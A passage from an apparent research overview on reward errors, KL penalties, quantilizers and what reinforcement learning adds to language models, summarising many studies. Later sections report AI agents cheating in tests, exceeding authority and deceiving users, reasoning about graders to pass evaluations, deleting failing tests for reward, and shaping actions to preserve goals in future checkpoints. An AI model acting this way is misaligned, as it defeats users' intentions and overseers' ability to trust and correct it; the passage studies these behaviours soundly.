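| Penalty 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| Penalty 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.78 |
| Penalty 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

A strong penalty lets the policy use the reward's correct ranking of the good answer above the fair one, while keeping the flawed answer rare. As the penalty weakens, the odds of the flawed answer against the good one grow by a factor of *e* to the power 0.1/λ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the effect of errors in the proxy grows exponentially as the penalty falls.

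The evidence that the penalty works better than stopping training early is weaker. Gao and colleagues found that, for a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes omit the penalty.

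### When the errors have heavy tails

Whether a penalty can work depends on how often enormous errors in the reward occur. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy must diverge by at least 50 nats to gain 10 points from errors alone, by the same kind of bound as above. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³. An error above a million occurs once in 10¹⁸ of the imitator's answers. A policy that raises that rate to once in 100,000 gains at least 10 points on average but diverges by only about 0.0003 nats, so hardly any penalty would prevent this.

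*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the imitator and no more true value. It also proves that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty on divergence keeps increasing true value, provided that true value has no upper limit.

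Researchers examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for answers with extreme scores. If a policy gave the best of these answers 1% of the time, it would diverge by about 13 nats and gain only 0.03 points, so this would be a very ineffective way for an agent to exploit the reward.

But the reassuring half of their theorem assumes independence, and they think real reward models violate it. In one of their counterexamples, the reward is accurate for very good and very bad answers but has large random errors for average ones. The highest scores then go to average answers, so strong optimization achieves nothing even though the errors are light-tailed. This kind of dependence could also explain the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed.

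### When the imitator is unsure

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a different weakness. The penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator rather than to the people the imitator learned from. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator doesn't know what those people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. A reward-trained agent can seek out those actions while incurring only a small penalty.

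Their proof uses an ideal predictor that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. One program copies the demonstrators until some simple event happens for the first time, then pursues reward. Its predictions match those of a program that always copies them until that event, so recordings from before the event can't rule it out. If the switch took 20 extra bits of code, the program that switches would have about a millionth of the weight of the one that always copies. An agent that adopted it would incur a one-time penalty of about 14 nats, however long it then continued. More recordings help only by making simple first-time events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

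Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They used PPO to train an agent to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in the replies of a student played by the original Mixtral. They limited the agent's divergence from the original to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, a safe 0.5 out of 1. Establishing the silence used most of the 20 nats, and each further empty message added very little divergence. With the 10-nat limit, the agent learned to stay silent only part of the time.

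A limit of 10 nats roughly corresponds to allowing behavior that the imitator would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers meet a student's remarks with repeated silence even that often. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. The experiment shows that a limit per conversation can leave room for a complete change of behavior. However, the behavior was annoying rather than catastrophic, and the experiment doesn't test the claim that the most dangerous policies are simple enough to need few nats.

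Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probability left over across all actions is the chance that it asks a person for help. If the set includes the true model, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build such an imitator.

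### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, falls between copying and maximizing. It ranks the imitator's possible actions by reward and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to the imitator's probabilities. When *q* = 1, it is the same as the imitator, and as *q* shrinks toward zero, it approaches always choosing the highest-reward action the imitator might take.

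In the example with three answers, the top half contains the flawed answer (2%) and 48 of the good answer's 49 percentage points. The quantilizer therefore gives the flawed answer 4% of the time and averages 0.88, better than any policy in the table. With the top tenth, it gives the flawed answer 20% of the time and averages 0.80, and with only the top 2%, it always gives the flawed answer.

A quantilizer's main attraction is that, whatever the reward, no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the imitator. If the imitator does something disastrous once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does it at most once in 100,000, even if the reward gives disasters the highest score. Leike and colleagues report a related finding by Everitt and colleagues that picking at random among good-enough options greatly reduces the loss when the reward is wrong in only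 a small fraction of situations.

The guarantee limits harm only relative to the imitator, so if the imitator causes harm once in 100 attempts, the same quantilizer could cause it once in ten. The guarantee also requires the agent to quantilize whole plans. If it instead picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence could become 10¹⁰ times as likely. When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a very small *q* gives no improvement over the imitator. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case, if an agent accepts only choices with rewards above a threshold, the average true value of those choices returns to the imitator's as the threshold rises.

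### Learning well from wrong rewards

In some offline tests, value-based agents have done well even when the reward was completely wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed, then trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods.

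In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward quickly without falling. With several sets of recordings, agents trained on wrong rewards hopped better than a policy trained to imitate the same recordings. A few of these agents also did better than agents trained on the true reward.

Li and colleagues explain this by a combination of pessimism and helpful data. The recordings stopped when the robot fell, so they don't show what happens after a fall. Pessimistic methods assign a very low value to situations the recordings don't cover. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount is 0.9, so the worst possible future is worth −10. If reversing the sign makes each good hop worth −0.5, hopping forever is worth −5, which is still better than falling. The agent therefore learns to stay upright, and in these recordings the robots that stayed upright longest had usually also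 hopped well.

For these tests, Li and colleagues deleted the final steps that marked a fall as the end of an episode. Otherwise, an agent could have learned to prefer falling because it ended the negative rewards.

The effect disappeared when the recordings didn't favor good behavior. In a running task where every recording lasted 1,000 steps, agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than a clone. The reward also mattered more when the recordings came from a mixture of good and bad policies, because an agent could then stay within the data in many ways. Broad data, which usually helps offline learning, removed the protection against a wrong reward here.

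These agents tolerated errors in the reward because their training kept them close to recorded behavior, much as a penalty keeps a language model close to its imitation-trained version. A Q-learner that explores lacks this protection. Li and colleagues also warn that recorded behavior can be biased against what the user wants, so even a correct reward may not produce the right behavior.

### Errors that an imitator copies

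A faulty reward doesn't affect a clone, but the clone can't distinguish a demonstrator's mistakes from good decisions. One of the basic limits of cloning listed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is that a clone can't easily improve on the policy that produced its data. At the junction, copying the 40% of demonstrators who turned left lowers the clone's score by 2.4 points per episode.

Copying tends to keep a mistake at its original frequency. Suppose 30% of writers repeat a popular myth, and the people who rate answers slightly prefer the myth to the truth. A model trained to imitate these writers, if it samples its answers, repeats the myth about 30% of the time, while a model trained hard to maximize the ratings could learn to repeat it every time.

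A clone can also inherit the effects of a faulty reward it never received. If it imitates the Q-learner that switched to the left turn, it will always turn left too, and nobody will find the fault by inspecting the clone's training.

If the engineers repair the junction so that the left turn earns a reward of 3 again, the Q-learner's estimate for "left" drops from 12 to 7.5 after one trip, and it immediately prefers right again. A policy-gradient agent that had come to turn left 99% of the time would need about 180 average updates to get back to even odds. The clone keeps turning left until someone records new demonstrations. The value-based agent's sensitivity to reward makes it quick to follow both a faulty reward and its correction.

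## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained language model

Developers usually build a language model in three stages. They first pretrain a network to predict text by an enormous number of writers, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it on demonstrations, such as good answers to users' questions. This is behavioral cloning again, with far fewer and more carefully chosen demonstrators. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which has two main forms. One rewards answers that score highly with a reward model trained on people's preferences. The other uses tasks that a program can check, and gives a reward of 1 if a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

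Some developers add another round of prediction on selected text, called mid-training, and some apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Many developers now also train models as agents. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, describes algorithms that let the model learn from long interactions.

### A simulator of many characters

A base model has no single demonstrator to copy, so the goals in its output depend on the text it is continuing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. A base model continued the story with David, who secretly wants the same job, writing her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent David's ambition, but the ambition is the character's rather than its own. Given a different story, the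 same model would write just as fluently about a loyal friend.

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by a writer known as Janus, distinguishes the model from the characters it simulates. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introduction for general readers, recommends the essay.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, says that users are talking to a character in a story the AI generates. The account explains why models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people, and why this didn't happen when the user's prompt explicitly asked for insecure code during training.

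A strict version of the account treats training as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a model initially assigns a 90% chance that the Assistant is a careful programmer, who writes insecure code 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is a saboteur, who writes it half the time. Training on one insecure answer raises the saboteur's probability to 85%. If the user asked for insecure code and both characters would supply it equally often, the probability stays at 10%. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong but the broader account predicts behavior well.

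They are less sure whether the Assistant is the only source of goals. The network might remain a neutral simulator, with all the goals belonging to its characters. It might instead have alien goals of its own and play the Assistant only when doing so serves those goals. An intermediate possibility is that it has learned to choose among characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever character engaged them most. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its characters had that goal.

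More reinforcement learning could make the account less accurate. In the forum discussion of *The persona selection model*, a commenter cites a scenario in which such training distorts the model's existing character instead of switching to a new one. This resembles Byrnes's argument that selecting for what works gradually replaces what a model learned from people. Marks and colleagues also expect very large amounts of later training to create more opportunities for goals that don't belong to any character, although they didn't notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025. How well the account holds up depends largely on how much reinforcement learning teaches a model to do things it couldn't do before.

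### Evidence that most of the skill was already there

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They let each model attempt each problem many times and counted the problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeded, a measure called pass@*k*.

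Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as *k* increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. The researchers read one base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems it had solved and found at least one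 valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

Rare skills may disappear because training seldom rewards them. GRPO scores each answer against the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every answer fails. With eight answers and a success rate of 2%, all eight fail 85% of the time. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the network. In this study, a penalty for moving away from the imitator's distribution left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

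Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found little difference between them. With each one, the trained model's pass@1 was roughly 43 points below the base model's pass@256. All six adjust the policy directly, so the comparison doesn't show what a Q-learner would have learned.

If reinforcement learning only makes likely answers more likely, the same result should be possible without further training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by choosing whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model. Their program writes part of an answer, rewrites it from a random point, and tends to keep whichever version has the higher probability. It repeats this many times, generating about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

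Sharpening whole answers differs from sharpening each token. Suppose a model starts with token *a* 40% of the time, after which it always continues the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with *b* and then splits evenly between two continuations. Raising each token's probability to the fourth power and rescaling makes the model start with *a* only 16% of the time. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole answers makes it start with *a* 61% of the time, because *a* leads to the most probable answer.

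Karan and Du's method, called power sampling, came close to reinforcement learning on a standard set of mathematics problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, later tested it on the same problems with other models and found a much smaller benefit:

| Method | Karan and Du, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zhang, Lu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6% | not reported |
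| Lower temperature | 69.0% | 71.1% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 73.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 84.4% |

Lowering the temperature accounts for most of the gain that Karan and Du reported. Power sampling then closed 61% of the remaining gap in their test but only 18% in the later one. On 120 harder competition problems, reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, while power sampling did not consistently help. Sharpening therefore explains part of what training does, and a smaller part on hard problems.

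### Learning when to use a skill

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, suggest that training teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has. They studied nine pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained to reason at length. In each trained model, they identified 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or backtracking. They then had the base model generate text. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the trained model's activations to decide which kind of step was needed and added a vector to the base model's activations to induce it.

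These hybrids recovered about 76% of the trained model's advantage in the four pairs trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% in the four pairs trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitating a stronger model teaches it new ones. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Imitation can therefore add more new skill than reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned partly through reinforcement.

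The vectors are weaker evidence than they appear. Venhoff and colleagues trained them to make the base model produce the trained model's next tokens, so some of the skill may have come from the vectors. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a vector taken from a base model made a reasoning model backtrack but did not make the base model backtrack. A base model can apparently represent something related to backtracking without using it to backtrack.

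Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested timing, but used the trained model's tokens directly. Their hybrid used the trained model's first choice at the about 4% of positions where the two models' first choices differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain on the competition problems. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%.

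The hybrid borrowed only four percent of its tokens, but each one affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, and the hybrid's answers were almost twice as long as the base model's. Knowing which token to borrow was the difficult part. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%.

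The hybrid also avoided some of the narrowing. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The choices learned through reinforcement learning were therefore useful even on problems the trained model failed to solve alone.

### Evidence for new abilities

Reinforcement learning has more to add on kinds of tasks that the base model always fails. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this with small models whose entire training they controlled. They pretrained the models on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths.

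On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, also raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points. Training on much longer problems helped less because the model almost never earned a reward. The models also needed some exposure to a problem's setting during pretraining. When the researchers put familiar arithmetic into a different setting, reinforcement learning failed if that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but succeeded at 1%.

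Studies of larger models mostly fit this explanation. *h1* (2025) reports that training on progressively longer chains of problems produced gains that persisted at 128 attempts, while ordinary training on the short problems did not. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning combines skills into new ones only after a model has learned the component skills. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but when applied after fine-tuning on demonstrations, it mainly made answers the model could already produce more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at 256 attempts, but its method includes guidance from a teacher, so the gains can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

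Longer training may also help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when training continued for another 2,000 steps after progress had apparently stopped. The same paper examines 29 simpler problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning and finds that its base version could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

Agents that use tools provide a different kind of test, because an early action determines what information they have later. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that scored higher with its best of two attempts than its base model did with its best of sixteen. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used questions that require two searches, such as one to find a film's director and another to find the director's nationality. They trained one copy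 of a model by GRPO and another by imitating expert searches, both on the same 200 problems. With 64 attempts per question, the reinforcement-trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions, the original model 77 and the imitation-trained agent 73.

The reinforcement-trained agent solved five questions that the original model missed, and missed one that the original model solved. If training had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The agent's lead over the imitator is more convincing, because it solved nine questions that the imitator missed and missed only one that the imitator solved. But the two had very different amounts of practice, since the imitator learned from 200 constructed demonstrations and the reinforcement-trained agent made thousands of its own attempts.

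No finite number of failed attempts by the pretrained model can prove that an ability is new, because a model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts will still fail 128 times in a row more than half the time. The two sides of this dispute are therefore partly describing the same change, in which training makes a rare success common, but they disagree about how rare that success was before training.

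### Whether models become more goal-seeking

A model can become a much more effective agent just by using its existing skills more reliably. If it can't recover from mistakes, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task only 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. Greater reliability counteracts the incoherence that researchers have measured in long reasoning, but it doesn't by itself show that a model is more directed toward outcomes. Zhai and colleagues found that their agent improved mainly in how it used retrieved information, not in what it searched for.

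Marks and colleagues compared a model more directly before and after training. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to flip a coin, then assign a harmless probability puzzle if it landed heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the trained model gave substantially more probability to the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each result about 50%.

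The Assistant's preferences had therefore spread to text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. This could be a sign of goals that extend across contexts, or of a simpler habit of avoiding harmful subjects, since trained models also refuse to continue dangerous instructions outside a conversation. The comparison covers all the training after pretraining, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

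OpenAI tracked a model during reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its capabilities. By the end, the model sometimes reasoned elaborately about whether it was in a test or in training and what the graders would reward. This reasoning was sometimes wrong. In one test designed to reward refusing dangerous instructions, the model concluded that it should follow them. This fits Turner's 2025 concession that reinforcement learning may strengthen a pretrained model's thoughts about reward.

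*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a forum post, mentions evidence that models sometimes adjust their actions based on how those actions will affect later checkpoints, and that in some cases they describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves. This resembles Turner's hypothetical agent, which avoids a blueberry so that training won't make it stop caring about raspberries.

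If a model did this to preserve its current goals, it would show an instrumental tendency, because an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps that goal. But the tendency may not come from reinforcement learning. The model could have learned the idea from human writing about AI and reproduced it as something an AI character would think. Outsiders would need the training data or earlier checkpoints to test which explanation is right, and developers often keep these private. For example, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* outlines the reinforcement learning behind GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5, but lists the training data specific to GLM-5.3 as undisclosed.

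### Cheating by current agents

An agent that breaks rules to complete a task puts the result ahead of the permitted means. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, measured this in cybersecurity tests without prompting any model to cheat. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Another language model checked the records for cheating and could miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

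The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out forbidden actions after raising concerns about them, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. Misunderstanding the rules therefore doesn't fully explain what these models did. Outside such tests, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and used some form of deception. The list can't show how common such incidents are because it doesn't include the tasks that went well.

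Even models from the same developer can differ greatly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target, which would count as cheating under AISI's definition. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's product safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test in response to an earlier incident, and if it also trained the newer model on similar situations, the improvement may not extend far beyond them.

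Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning, so its use alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The rewards and data used in training may matter more. If a coding task gives full reward for deleting a failing test, training strengthens that behavior, but if the task detects and penalizes the deletion, training weakens it. Similarly, in the text games, a penalty during training removed most of a Q-learner's extra power-seeking and left most of its skill.

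The comparison between the two OpenAI models doesn't show what caused the difference. The models may also differ in size, skill and pretraining data, and one may recognize tests more easily and behave better as a result. Developers rarely publish their reward functions or say how much reinforcement learning each model received, so outsiders can't check whether cheating rises with the amount of training or depends on what the training rewarded. A developer could find out by running the same scenarios on one model after fine-tuning on demonstrations and at several points during reinforcement learning. It could then close the loopholes in the training tasks and repeat the experiment.
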